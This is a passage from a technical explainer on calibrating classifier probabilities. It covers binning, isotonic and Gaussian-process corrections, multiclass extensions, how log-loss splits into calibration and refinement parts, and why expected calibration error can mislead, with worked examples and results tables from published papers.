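**Bayesian binning into quantiles** removes the need to choose a number of bins. It fits many quantile binnings and averages their probabilities, weighting each binning by how well it fits the calibration labels. The weights come from Bayes' rule, with every binning equally likely at the start. If a binning with weight 0.75 maps a score to 0.70 and another with weight 0.25 maps it to 0.80, the result is 0.725. The output is still a step function, but with more and smaller steps than a single binning would give.

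**Beta calibration** returns to a fixed formula:

$$\sigma\bigl(a \log p - b \log(1-p) + c\bigr)$$

Neither $a$ nor $b$ can be negative, which keeps the curve from decreasing. When they are equal, the formula is Platt scaling applied to the logit, and with $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$ it leaves every probability unchanged. Unequal values adjust the two ends of the range differently. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0$, a probability of 0.90 falls to 0.74, while one of 0.10 barely changes. The formula is exactly right if, within each class, the model's probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1.

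**Venn–Abers calibration** gets two probabilities for each new input from its two isotonic fits, $p_0$ with the input labelled 0 and $p_1$ with it labelled 1. The usual way to combine them is

$$\frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1}.$$

Suppose a new input scores 0.95 in the example. Labelling it 0 merges the last five examples into one block with an average of 0.6, so $p_0 = 0.6$, while labelling it 1 gives $p_1 = 1$. The combined value is 1/1.4 = 0.71, well below the 1 that isotonic regression would give. The combined value can never be exactly 0 or 1, and a wide gap between $p_0$ and $p_1$ is a sign of little data near that score.

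**Spline calibration** fits a smooth curve made of cubic pieces by minimising a loss on the calibration set plus a penalty on how sharply the curve bends. A strong penalty gives a nearly straight line, while a weak one lets the curve follow the noise. A variant first sorts the examples by score and fits the curve to a running count of positives, which is much less noisy than the labels themselves. The slope of that curve is the corrected probability. For example, if positives among the lowest-scoring 80% of examples make up 40% of the whole set, and those among the lowest 90% make up 49%, then 90% of the examples in between are positive.

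### One-versus-rest

The simplest way to use any of these methods with more than two classes is one-versus-rest. For each class, the user fits a separate curve that predicts whether an image belongs to that class. For a new image, the user applies each curve to the probability for its class. The results rarely sum to one, so the user divides each by their sum.

Suppose a network gives an image probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 for classes A, B and C. In the calibration set, A was correct for 36% of the images where the network gave A a probability of about 0.50. B was correct for 48% of the images where its probability was about 0.40, and C for 6% of the images where its probability was about 0.10.

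| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's output | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| After separate corrections | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| After rescaling | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

The separate curves change the predicted class from A to B, since dividing by a common sum cannot alter the order. But the rescaling partly undoes the correction by raising A's probability from the 0.36 that the calibration data supported to 0.40.

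It is hard to tell from these numbers whether the switch to B is an improvement. Each curve uses only one class's probability, so the curve for A gives the same result for this image as for one with probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The 36% and 48% therefore describe two different groups of images, and neither group necessarily resembles this image. Gupta and Ramdas correct only the top class's probability and don't rescale it, but then the output is no longer a full set of probabilities.

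One-versus-rest also spreads the calibration data thinly. With 1,000 images and equally common classes, each curve has the following to work with.

| Number of classes | Images of the class | Images of all other classes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 900 |
| 100 | 10 | 990 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 999 |

A calibration set of this size is not unusual. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel, 2020) used 1,000 images for each of MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. A random draw of 1,000 images would leave about 37% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with no images, and isotonic regression would then give those classes a probability of zero for every input. For a class with one image, the curve depends on where that image ranks among all the images by their score for the class. Scores below that image's score get a probability of zero. Scores at or above it get 1 if the image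 ranks first, or 0.2 if four other images score higher.

### One shared curve with a Gaussian process

Using the same curve for every class solves the shortage, because all 1,000 images then help to fit it. Temperature scaling does this with a straight line. Wenger and colleagues replace the line with a function $g$ that has no fixed shape:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{g(z_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{g(z_j)}}$$

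If the fit gives $g(4) = 3$, $g(2) = 1.8$ and $g(0) = 0$, logits of 4, 2 and 0 produce probabilities of 0.74, 0.22 and 0.04 instead of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. No single temperature can produce these probabilities, because it would shrink both gaps between the logits by the same factor.

Wenger and colleagues give this free function a Gaussian process prior to keep it from fitting noise. The prior is a probability distribution over functions, under which the values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. A mean function sets the curve's shape before any data arrive, and a kernel sets how strongly the values at nearby points are correlated. They choose the mean $g(z) = z$ for logits, or $g(p) = \ln p$ for models such as forests that output probabilities. Both choices amount to assuming that the model is already calibrated. The curve departs from the mean function only where the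 calibration labels support a change, so a well-calibrated network should come out nearly unchanged.

Bayes' rule would combine the prior with the labels, but the softmax makes the exact answer impossible to write down. Even a normal approximation would be expensive, because 1,000 images with 100 classes involve 100,000 values of $g$, and the computing time grows with the cube of that number. Variational inference turns the task into an optimisation. Wenger and colleagues describe the curve by its values at only ten points, whose positions the fit also chooses, and look for the normal distribution $q$ over those values that maximises

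$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p_{i,y_i}\right] - \text{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{prior}).$$

The sum is minus the total log-loss on the calibration set, averaged over curves drawn from $q$. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from the prior. Maximising the difference rewards a good fit and penalises any departure from "no correction needed". The averages have no exact formula, so the method approximates them with a second-order Taylor expansion.

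For a new image, the method draws 100 sets of values of $g$, computes the probabilities for each set and averages them. Using only the mean curve is about ten times faster when there are many classes and barely changes ECE, but still takes about ten times as long as temperature scaling.

An increasing $g$ leaves every predicted class unchanged, as temperature scaling does. The prior mean is increasing, so the fitted curve usually is too, but the method does not enforce this. If the curve dipped so that $g(3.8) = 3.1$ and $g(4) = 3$, an image with top logits of 4 and 3.8 would switch classes. Wenger and colleagues found little effect on accuracy in their experiments and suggest that future work could force the curve to increase. Berta and colleagues left the method out of CalArena because its code is deprecated.

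### Isotonic regression for more than two classes

Isotonic regression can also use one curve for all classes. Flattened isotonic regression pools the probabilities of all the classes into one yes-or-no problem, fits a single staircase and rescales the results to sum to 1 for each image. With 1,000 images and 100 classes, the pool contains 100,000 probabilities, of which 1,000 belong to the true class. A shared staircase never reverses the order of two classes, though it can make them tie. But the fit doesn't account for the rescaling, which may make a correct value wrong.

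Arad and Rosset correct this by choosing the staircase $g$ that minimises the log-loss of the rescaled probabilities,

$$\frac{g(p_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} g(p_j)}.$$

Arad and Rosset call their method NA-FIR, for normalization-aware flattened isotonic regression. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm no longer solves the problem, because changing one step now affects the probabilities of other classes, and the loss can have several local minima. Instead, they start from the staircase that ordinary isotonic regression produces, split its largest blocks, and then repeatedly move a randomly chosen step up or down. They keep changes that reduce the loss and occasionally accept one that doesn't, to escape poor solutions. The search runs for up to 100,000 rounds and took about 15 minutes on ImageNet, compared with seconds for temperature scaling.

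Their other method, sorted cumulative isotonic regression (SCIR), sorts each image's probabilities from high to low and keeps a running total. It then estimates how often the true class is among the top one, the top two and so on, using a function that cannot decrease as either the running total or the number of classes included grows. For example, an image with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has running totals of 0.6, 0.9 and 1. If the true class is the top one for 50% of such images and among the top two for 85%, subtraction gives corrected probabilities of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15, which sum to one without rescaling.

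However, the differences may not keep their order. If the 50% were 40%, the result would be 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, and the predicted class would change. When two neighbouring estimates are equal, the class between them gets a probability of zero, so Arad and Rosset add a small constant to every class's probability. Computing time also rises steeply with the number of classes, from one second for a five-class set of reviews to about two hours for ImageNet.

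They tested both methods on 75 models across seven image and text datasets. The results for a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100 show how much each method helps.

| Correction | Accuracy | ECE | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 21.0% | 2.06 |
| Temperature scaling | 75.5% | 5.1% | 1.19 |
| One-versus-rest isotonic | 75.3% | 8.0% | 1.72 |
| Flattened isotonic | 75.5% | 7.6% | 1.19 |
| NA-FIR | 75.5% | 4.9% | 1.11 |
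| SCIR | 75.2% | 1.6% | 1.20 |

Sharing the staircase accounts for most of the improvement in log-loss over one-versus-rest, and allowing for the rescaling adds a little more. SCIR has by far the lowest ECE, as expected, since its estimate for the top class directly targets top-class calibration, but it does less well on log-loss. On a more accurate network that was already well calibrated, SCIR lowered ECE from 3.3% to 0.9% but raised log-loss from 0.42 to 0.47. Arad and Rosset attribute the increase in log-loss to probabilities close to zero.

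NA-FIR had the best average rank on log-loss for five of the seven datasets. Temperature scaling ranked best on the food photographs, and matrix scaling on the five-class reviews, which had plenty of examples of every class. The comparison did not include structured matrix scaling, and Berta and colleagues found no public code for either new method, so it is still unknown how these methods would rank against each other.

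*Brenier Isotonic Regression* (Bao, Eshraghi and Wang, 2026) extends the non-decreasing condition to vectors, so that the correction can use the entire probability vector. A function of a single number is non-decreasing when swapping two of its outputs never reduces the total squared distance between inputs and outputs. For example, if inputs of 0.2 and 0.8 have outputs of 0.3 and 0.6, the total is 0.05, and swapping the outputs would raise it to 0.41. A function of vectors is called cyclically monotone if no reshuffling of its outputs among any group of inputs reduces this total, and the softmax is one such function.

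Their method picks a small number of output vectors, such as 15, 30 or 50. It assigns an equal share of the calibration predictions to each vector, using the assignment with the lowest total squared distance, which guarantees cyclic monotonicity. It then adjusts the vectors to bring them closer to the true labels, and recomputes the assignment after each adjustment. A new prediction gets the output vector of the region it falls into. With two classes and as many output vectors as examples, the method reproduces ordinary isotonic regression.

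Bao and colleagues tested it on six tabular datasets with three to six classes and 214 to 1,728 examples. They measured calibration error over the full probability vector rather than only the top class. For a small neural network, their method with 15 output vectors had lower calibration error than one-versus-rest isotonic regression on five of the six datasets, but also lower accuracy on five of the six. Most of the accuracy differences are small, and the smallest test set has only about 43 examples, so a single prediction there changes accuracy by more than two percentage points. Their results for support vector machines are harder to interpret. On one dataset, temperature scaling appears to reduce accuracy from 88% to 26%, but dividing a fixed set of scores by a positive number cannot change which class scores highest.

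Using very few output vectors can also make the method look better than it is. Bao and colleagues note that calibration error drops in this case only because the predictions approach an overall average. More vectors take longer to fit, with the time rising from 28 seconds for 15 vectors to 256 seconds for 50 on a ten-class dataset with 1,484 examples. The number of vectors should normally exceed the number of classes, so ImageNet would need more than 1,000 vectors of 1,000 probabilities each, which is about as many fitted numbers as matrix scaling uses.

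## When can calibration error fall while accuracy or log-loss gets worse?

Log-loss and the Brier score each combine calibration error with refinement error. Recalibration can remove calibration error, but it can only increase refinement error or leave it unchanged. It therefore raises log-loss if the refinement error it adds exceeds the calibration error it removes. Because expected calibration error (ECE) measures only part of the calibration error, log-loss can also rise while ECE falls.

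### Splitting a proper score in two

Take all the inputs that receive the same probability vector $q$ from a model, and let $c_k$ be the share of them that belong to class $k$. Their expected log-loss is $-\sum_k c_k \log q_k$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_k c_k \log c_k$ gives

$$-\sum_k c_k \log q_k = \sum_k c_k \log\frac{c_k}{q_k} + \Bigl(-\sum_k c_k \log c_k\Bigr).$$

The first term on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true frequencies $c$ and the output $q$. It measures calibration error because it is never negative and is zero only when $q = c$. The second term, the entropy of $c$, is the refinement error. It depends on which inputs share an output but not on the value of that output. Averaged over all the model's outputs, the two terms add up to its total log-loss.

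The Brier score splits in the same way. Class $k$ contributes $(1-q_k)^2$ when it is the true class and $q_k^2$ when it is not, so the expected score is

$$\sum_k \left[c_k(1-q_k)^2 + (1-c_k)q_k^2\right] = \sum_k (q_k-c_k)^2 + \sum_k c_k(1-c_k).$$

Sanders introduced this split for the Brier score in 1963, and Bröcker extended it to all proper scores in 2009, according to *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025).

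Refinement error is the sum of the grouping loss and the noise described earlier for forests. For log-loss, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) show in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that the grouping loss is a conditional mutual information. It measures how much more one could learn about the class from the input after seeing the model's output. A reliability diagram does not show the grouping loss.

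The calibration error in these formulas covers the entire probability vector, while ECE usually covers only the top class. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge) proves that the top-class version of either calibration term is never larger than the full version, so a large top-class error means the full vector is miscalibrated too.

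### Why a correction cannot reduce refinement error

The best possible correction replaces each output $q$ with the true frequencies $c$. This removes all the calibration error and leaves only the refinement error. The refinement error of a model $f$ is therefore the lowest expected loss that any function $h$ of its outputs can reach:

$$R(f) = \min_h \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell\bigl(h(f(X)),\,Y\bigr)\bigr],$$

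where $\ell$ is the proper score. After a correction $g$, the refinement error is

$$R(g \circ f) = \min_h \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell\bigl(h(g(f(X))),\,Y\bigr)\bigr].$$

Applying $g$ and then $h$ gives a function of the original outputs, so the minimum that defines $R(f)$ already includes it. Therefore $R(g \circ f) \ge R(f)$. If $g$ is one-to-one, we can undo it and then apply any function, so both minima cover the same functions of the original outputs and are equal.

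This proof, from Berta and colleagues, also shows that any correction that lowers expected log-loss must lower the calibration part of that loss by at least as much. The calibration and refinement parts need not trade off against each other. In the same paper, they analyse a linear model on two equally common classes whose features are normally distributed with the same covariance and opposite means. If the model does better than chance, the right temperature removes all its calibration error and leaves its refinement error unchanged.

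### Two perfect calibrations of the same model

Suppose a two-class model gives half its inputs a probability of 0.95 for the positive class and the other half 0.55, when the true rates are 0.90 and 0.50. One correction changes each group's probability to its true rate, while another gives both groups the overall rate of 0.70.

| Probabilities | ECE | Calibration part of log-loss | Refinement part of log-loss | Log-loss | Brier score |
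|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.55 (original) | 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.345 |
| 0.90 and 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.509 | 0.509 | 0.340 |
| 0.70 and 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.420 |

Both corrections bring ECE to zero, but the second makes log-loss much worse than no correction does. Accuracy is 70% in all three rows, so a table of accuracy and ECE would show no difference between the two corrections.

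With only two groups, merging them gives every input the same prediction, and no other correction leaves a higher refinement error. Merging does more damage when the groups differ more. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado use two equal groups with true rates of 0.9 and 0.1 and a constant prediction of 0.5. That prediction is perfectly calibrated, but its log-loss is 0.693 and its accuracy is 50%. Predicting each group's true rate would give a log-loss of 0.325 and an accuracy of 90%. No later correction can recover the difference, because the output no longer shows which group an input came from.

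### When the predicted class changes

A perfect correction of the full probability vector cannot lower accuracy. When the corrected probabilities equal the true class frequencies for each original output, choosing the most probable class is the best guess possible from that output. Accuracy falls when an imperfect correction ranks the wrong class first.

Accuracy can fall even when calibration error and log-loss both improve. Suppose a model assigns three classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 on a set of images, and the classes' true frequencies are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. Recalibration changes the probabilities to 0.41, 0.44 and 0.15. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.05 to 0.04, and log-loss falls from 1.024 to 1.014. But the model now predicts the second class, so its accuracy on these images drops from 45% to 40%.

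Vector scaling, matrix scaling, Dirichlet calibration and one-versus-rest methods can all reorder the classes. Chidambaram and Ge recalibrated a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 using 2,000 images. Isotonic regression cut ECE from 13.3% to 6.8%, but accuracy fell from 70.2% to 68.7%. Histogram binning cut ECE to 9.6% and accuracy to 65.8%.

With two classes, even a non-decreasing correction can change the prediction, for example by mapping a score of 0.55 to 0.45 when the cut-off is the usual 0.5. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that any cut-off on the corrected scores gives the same decisions as some cut-off on the original ones. A user can therefore recover the old decisions by moving the cut-off, unless the correction has created ties.

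Temperature scaling and the other order-preserving methods avoid the problem. Another option is to keep the original predicted class and correct only its confidence.

### Merging distinct scores

Merging two groups loses no information if their true rates are equal. If two equal-sized groups have rates $a$ and $b$, predicting their average rate for both adds $(a-b)^2/2$ to the refinement part of the Brier score. The increase is 0.08 for rates of 0.90 and 0.50, but only 0.0002 for rates of 0.90 and 0.88. Narrow bins therefore lose little information, though they also hold fewer calibration examples.

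Histogram binning, scaling-binning and isotonic regression all merge different scores into a single value. Isotonic regression is less harmful than fixed bins because it mostly merges neighbouring examples whose labels contradict the order of their scores. According to Berta and colleagues, it preserves the convex hull of the ROC curve, which plots the share of positives found against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the cut-off moves. They treat that hull as a stand-in for refinement. Corrections that use a different temperature for each image can also merge outputs, even though they are smooth.

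In two-class problems, a strictly increasing correction avoids merging different scores. Platt scaling with a positive multiplier is strictly increasing, and centered isotonic regression nearly is. With more classes, the correction has to be one-to-one on the whole probability vector, as temperature scaling is.

### Giving zero probability to something that happens

Suppose a step function assigns zero probability to a class for inputs that belong to that class 0.1% of the time. This error adds at most 0.001 to the class's calibration error, and top-class ECE may not include it at all. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the log-loss are both infinite.

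Many programs avoid infinite log-loss by clipping, which replaces a probability of zero with a tiny number. If that number is $10^{-15}$, one example whose true class was given zero probability has a log-loss of $-\log 10^{-15} = 34.5$, which adds about 0.035 to the average over 1,000 examples. This is nearly three times the 0.013 reduction from perfect recalibration in the two-group example. With clipping at $10^{-7}$, the increase would be only 0.016, so the reported log-loss partly depends on an arbitrary choice in the software. The Brier score would rise by at most 0.002 in either case.

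Histogram binning and isotonic regression are the methods most likely to make log-loss infinite by assigning zero probability to the true class, particularly in one-versus-rest calibration with many classes. Both had infinite log-loss on all six combinations of network and dataset that Chidambaram and Ge tested. Temperature scaling carries this risk only when the model itself outputs zeros, as forests often do.

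Adding one imaginary example of each outcome to every step prevents outputs of zero. A step with no positives among 50 examples then has an output of 1/52, or about 0.02. Mixing in a small uniform probability or using Venn–Abers also works. Switching to the Brier score only makes the problem less visible, because an output of zero still means that something is impossible, which matters if anyone acts on it.

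### Overfitting the calibration set

In the two-group example, a real correction would have to estimate the rates of 0.90 and 0.50 from labels. If it uses the observed frequency among $n$ calibration examples in each group, sampling error adds an average of $0.34/n$ to the Brier score. A perfect correction lowers the score by only 0.005, so a correction estimated from fewer than 68 examples per group worsens it on average.

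Recalibration needs fewer examples per group to improve ECE than to improve the Brier score. With 50 examples per group, ECE falls from 0.05 to about 0.045 on average, while the expected Brier score rises from 0.345 to 0.347. This happens because the Brier score squares each error, which gives an occasional bad estimate more weight than it has in ECE.

Methods with many parameters are most at risk of overfitting the calibration set, especially matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration with weak penalties, and one-versus-rest curves for rare classes. Their ECE on new data may well rise too, as it did when Guo and colleagues applied matrix scaling to CIFAR-100. The overfitting doesn't show up on the calibration set, because the correction was fitted to it. More calibration data, stronger penalties and simpler corrections reduce the risk, and results on a separate test set show whether they have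 worked.

### Why log-loss and ECE prefer different temperatures

Temperature scaling avoids the first two problems, since it never changes the predicted class or merges outputs. But users still have to choose which metric the temperature should minimise. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows that at the temperature with the lowest log-loss, the average log-loss equals the average entropy of the predictions, which is the loss the model would have if its own probabilities were correct. This is a single condition on an average over all images and classes, whereas a low ECE requires confidence to match accuracy separately in each bin, and only for the top class.

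In the two-group example, the logits are 2.94 and 0.20. For two classes, log-loss is lowest when the gaps between true rate and predicted probability, each multiplied by its logit, sum to zero. No temperature can bring the second group down to 0.50, so its gap is always negative, and the first group must have a small positive gap to balance it. The best temperature for log-loss is 1.36, which gives probabilities of 0.897 and 0.537. Opposite gaps don't cancel in ECE, so ECE is lowest at a temperature of 1.34, where the first group is exactly right at 0.900. Moving from 1.36 to 1.34 therefore lowers ECE from 0.020 to 0.019 but raises log-loss.

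With more classes, the lower-ranked ones add another source of disagreement, as the third class did in the earlier example with logits of 4, 2 and 0.

*On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) compares the best temperatures for six image networks.

| Dataset and network | Best for log-loss | Best for ECE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.683 | 1.761 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 1.715 | 1.802 |
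| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 1.438 | 1.524 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 1.380 | 1.469 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 1.207 | 1.227 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 1.054 | 1.024 |

The paper describes the two sets of temperatures as similar, and the largest difference is about 0.09. Choosing the temperature by ECE gave a higher value for five of the six networks, so choosing it by log-loss left those five slightly more confident.

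Calibration measures can also conflict. In *Decoupling of neural network calibration measures*, Wolf, Balaji and colleagues (2024) varied the temperature of a network that labels each pixel of a street scene. The temperature that minimised ECE did not minimise the area between the reliability curve and the diagonal. They attribute this to highly skewed confidences, which put so many predictions in the top bin that it dominated ECE.

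*Privacy Preserving Recalibration under Domain Shift* (2020) chooses the temperature that minimises ECE and reports that this often works better than minimising log-loss. This choice can worsen only the calibration part of log-loss, because changing the temperature leaves accuracy and refinement error unchanged. In the three-class example, it raised log-loss by only 0.002. More flexible corrections can also change accuracy and refinement error, so they can do much more damage even when ECE is low.

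### A trivial method with the lowest ECE

A constant probability vector would usually be easy to spot because of its poor accuracy. Chidambaram and Ge designed a trivial correction, called mean replacement, that preserves accuracy by keeping the network's predicted class. It replaces every confidence with the network's accuracy on the calibration set and divides the remaining probability equally among the other classes. If the network was right on 85% of the calibration images, every new image gets a confidence of 0.85.

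They compared it with standard methods on a vision transformer for ImageNet, using 10,000 images for calibration and 40,000 for testing.

| Correction | Accuracy | ECE | Log-loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 9.4% | 0.654 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 2.6% | 0.568 | 0.220 |
| Histogram binning | 82.0% | 5.1% | infinite | 0.272 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.8% | 4.5% | infinite | 0.241 |
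| Mean replacement | 85.1% | 0.2% | 1.447 | 0.275 |

Mean replacement has by far the lowest ECE and leaves accuracy unchanged, but it more than doubles log-loss. When the network is wrong, the true class gets 1/999 of the remaining 15%, or about 0.00015, which gives a log-loss of 8.8 for that image. Every image also gets the same confidence, so a user can't tell which predictions to check. The pattern held for three other ImageNet networks and for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ECE was never above 0.4%, while log-loss and the Brier score were always worse than with no correction.

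This matters because influential calibration papers often report only accuracy and ECE, or put other metrics in an appendix. Chidambaram and Ge do not dispute those papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed. They recommend choosing a proper scoring rule first and reporting it with its calibration component. They also propose a reliability diagram with a band around the curve. The band's width shows how much loss remains at each confidence level after subtracting the top-class calibration error.

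The proper score has to cover the full probability vector. Applying the Brier score, where lower is better, only to whether the top class is correct creates another loophole. With 1,000 classes, a model that is always wrong but has confidence just over 0.001 would score almost zero, while its full Brier score would be about 1.

Other calibration measures have the same weakness as ECE. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that replacing all predictions with their average never increases any of the calibration measures then known. ECE doesn't increase because averaging puts every prediction in the same bin, where overconfidence and underconfidence cancel and only the overall difference between confidence and accuracy remains. On a finite test set, a constant prediction can even score better than the true probabilities, because random variation creates gaps in every bin. The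 paper proposes a new measure that does not reward this strategy.

### Replies to the argument

In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Ferrer and Ramos (2024) go further than Chidambaram and Ge, arguing that calibration measures should play no part in judging a finished model. They would use only a proper score, divided by the score of the best constant prediction to make it easier to interpret. A value of 1 then means that the model is no better than that constant. In the two-group example, the normalized log-loss is 0.85 for the original model, 0.83 after correcting each group, and 1 after merging them. They consider calibration error useful during development, to show whether a correction would help, and measure it by how much the correction lowers the proper score.

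*All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2025) argues that log-loss alone can hide poor calibration, because a complex model can have a low log-loss simply by being accurate. In the paper's results, the uncorrected vision transformer had a lower log-loss than a ResNet-50 after temperature scaling (0.65 versus 0.89) but a higher ECE (9.4% versus 5.0%).

The objection is weaker for comparisons between corrections of the same model. Berta and colleagues argue in CalArena that no correction can reduce refinement error, so any real fall in a proper score must come from better calibration. They therefore judge corrections by the change in Brier score.

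The same 2025 paper's second objection is that proper scores can rank the same models differently. They can also rank corrections differently. On the vision transformer, mean replacement has a better log-loss than histogram binning, whose log-loss is infinite, but a slightly worse Brier score. A user who cares about rare but confident mistakes has reason to prefer log-loss, provided the software doesn't hide those mistakes by clipping the predicted probabilities.

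Calibration is also useful in its own right because it lets people take probabilities at face value. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) states that if the full probability vector is calibrated, acting as though it were correct is the best policy for someone who sees only that output. This holds even when the output is a useless constant, so one calibrated model can still be worse than another. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) gives an example in which a miscalibrated rain forecast that is nearly always right leads to better decisions than a calibrated one that always reports the base rate.

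The same thing happens in the two-group model with the earlier alarm, where a false alarm has a penalty of 4, a missed detection has a penalty of 1, and the cut-off is 0.8. With the original probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55, the alarm sounds only for the first group, and the average penalty is $(0.10 \times 4 + 0.50 \times 1)/2 = 0.45$. Correcting the probabilities to 0.90 and 0.50 leaves these decisions unchanged. If the groups are merged at 0.70, the alarm never sounds, and the average penalty rises to 0.70 even though ECE is zero.

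## How much do results change with the bins, the data split and the random seed?

Expected calibration error (ECE) is estimated from a finite set of test images, and the choice of bins can raise or lower it. Wide bins hide miscalibration when overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. Narrow bins hold so few images that chance gaps between confidence and accuracy look like miscalibration. Accuracy and log-loss don't depend on bins, but they do vary with the test images and the random seed used in training. This variation can be larger than the difference between two recalibration methods.

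### Errors that cancel within a bin

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example of how bin boundaries affect the ECE. A two-class model makes 450 predictions with confidence 0.52, all wrong, and 550 with confidence 0.58, all correct. With ten bins of equal width, all 1,000 predictions fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6. Their mean confidence is 0.553 and their accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is only 0.003. A bin boundary at 0.55 would separate the two groups and raise the ECE to 0.465.

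Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited test data, binning can only lower the measured calibration error or leave it unchanged. To see how much it hides in practice, they took a VGG16 network for ImageNet, fitted Platt scaling on 20,000 images, placed the bins using another 5,000, and measured the error on the remaining 25,000. With 15 bins the error seemed to be about 0.02, but finer bins suggested that it was at least twice that. (They measured the root mean square gap, and found the same pattern for ECE.)

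Temperature scaling, like Platt scaling, gives nearly every input its own probability, whereas histogram binning produces only a few distinct probabilities. Because ECE averages over the inputs in each bin, errors at different probabilities can cancel out. A table of ECEs can therefore understate the error of temperature scaling more than that of histogram binning.

### The noise floor

Using very narrow bins creates the opposite problem, because even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on a finite test set. Suppose $n$ test images fall evenly into $M$ bins, and the confidence is close to $p$ in all of them. Each bin holds $n/M$ images, so its accuracy varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)M/n}$. The average absolute size of a normally distributed error is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. ECE averages the absolute gaps, so its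 expected value is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)M}{n}}.$$

At a confidence of 0.9, this noise floor has the following values.

| Test images | 15 bins | 100 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.013 | 0.034 |
| 9,000 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| 25,000 | 0.006 | 0.015 |

The floor halves with four times as many images and doubles with four times as many bins. Noise could therefore explain part of the increase that Kumar and colleagues saw with finer bins, unless the estimate corrects for it.

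The floor inflates ECE less as the real error grows. With 9,000 images and 15 bins, a model that is overconfident by 0.05 in every bin has an expected ECE of almost exactly 0.05, because chance rarely reverses such a large gap. A model that is overconfident by only 0.005 has an expected ECE of 0.0106, barely above the 0.0098 of a perfectly calibrated model. ECE is therefore most misleading for well-calibrated models, which recalibration is supposed to produce. It can show that a correction helped a badly calibrated network, but it often can't show which of two good corrections is better.

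The floor is lower when most predictions share a few bins. If bin $m$ holds a share $w_m$ of the images and has confidence $p_m$, the formula becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}\,\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sqrt{w_m\,p_m(1-p_m)}.$$

Suppose 90% of 9,000 predictions have a confidence of about 0.99 and fall into the top one of 15 equal-width bins, while the rest spread evenly over the five bins between 0.53 and 0.87. The floor then falls to about 0.003, partly because the top bin averages over 8,100 images and partly because accuracy varies less when it is close to 100%. The mean-replacement trick described earlier is the extreme case, since it puts every prediction in one bin. With a confidence of about 0.85 and 40,000 test images, its floor is only 0.0014 (0.14%), which helps explain how it could reach an ECE of 0.2%.

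Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, estimated how many images are needed to detect miscalibration. They simulated models with known calibration errors and allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm. Detecting an error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 images. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10 points were reliably detectable. They measured error as the root mean square gap between confidence and accuracy, so these thresholds do not translate exactly into ECE.

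Squared gaps make the noise easier to remove, because its expected contribution to each one is known. The debiased estimator, which meteorologists developed, subtracts

$$\frac{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}{n_m-1}$$

from the squared gap in each bin, where $\bar{y}$ is the bin's accuracy and $n_m$ is its number of images. For a bin of 600 images with a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.92, the squared gap is 0.00040 and the subtraction leaves 0.00028. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of images needed for a reasonable estimate then grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of the number itself. When they drew repeated samples from 7,000 CIFAR-10 images, the debiased estimates were much closer to the value for the full set, especially with many bins or few images.

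### Different measures pick different winners

Nixon and colleagues applied eight recalibration methods to one wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and ranked them with 32 versions of calibration error. The versions used bins of equal width or equal count, covered all classes or only the top one, pooled the classes or treated each separately, kept or ignored tiny probabilities, and used absolute or squared gaps between confidence and accuracy. Six of the eight methods came first on at least one version. Temperature scaling came first on standard ECE but third on ECE computed separately for each predicted class. Some of these changes in rank may be noise, since the best ECEs were around 0.01.

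A method can also score better on a measure that resembles it. Histogram binning sets each bin's probability to the bin's accuracy on the calibration set, and ECE is calculated in a similar way, from the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin.

| Dataset and measure | Before | After histogram binning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 0.024 | 0.007 | 71% |
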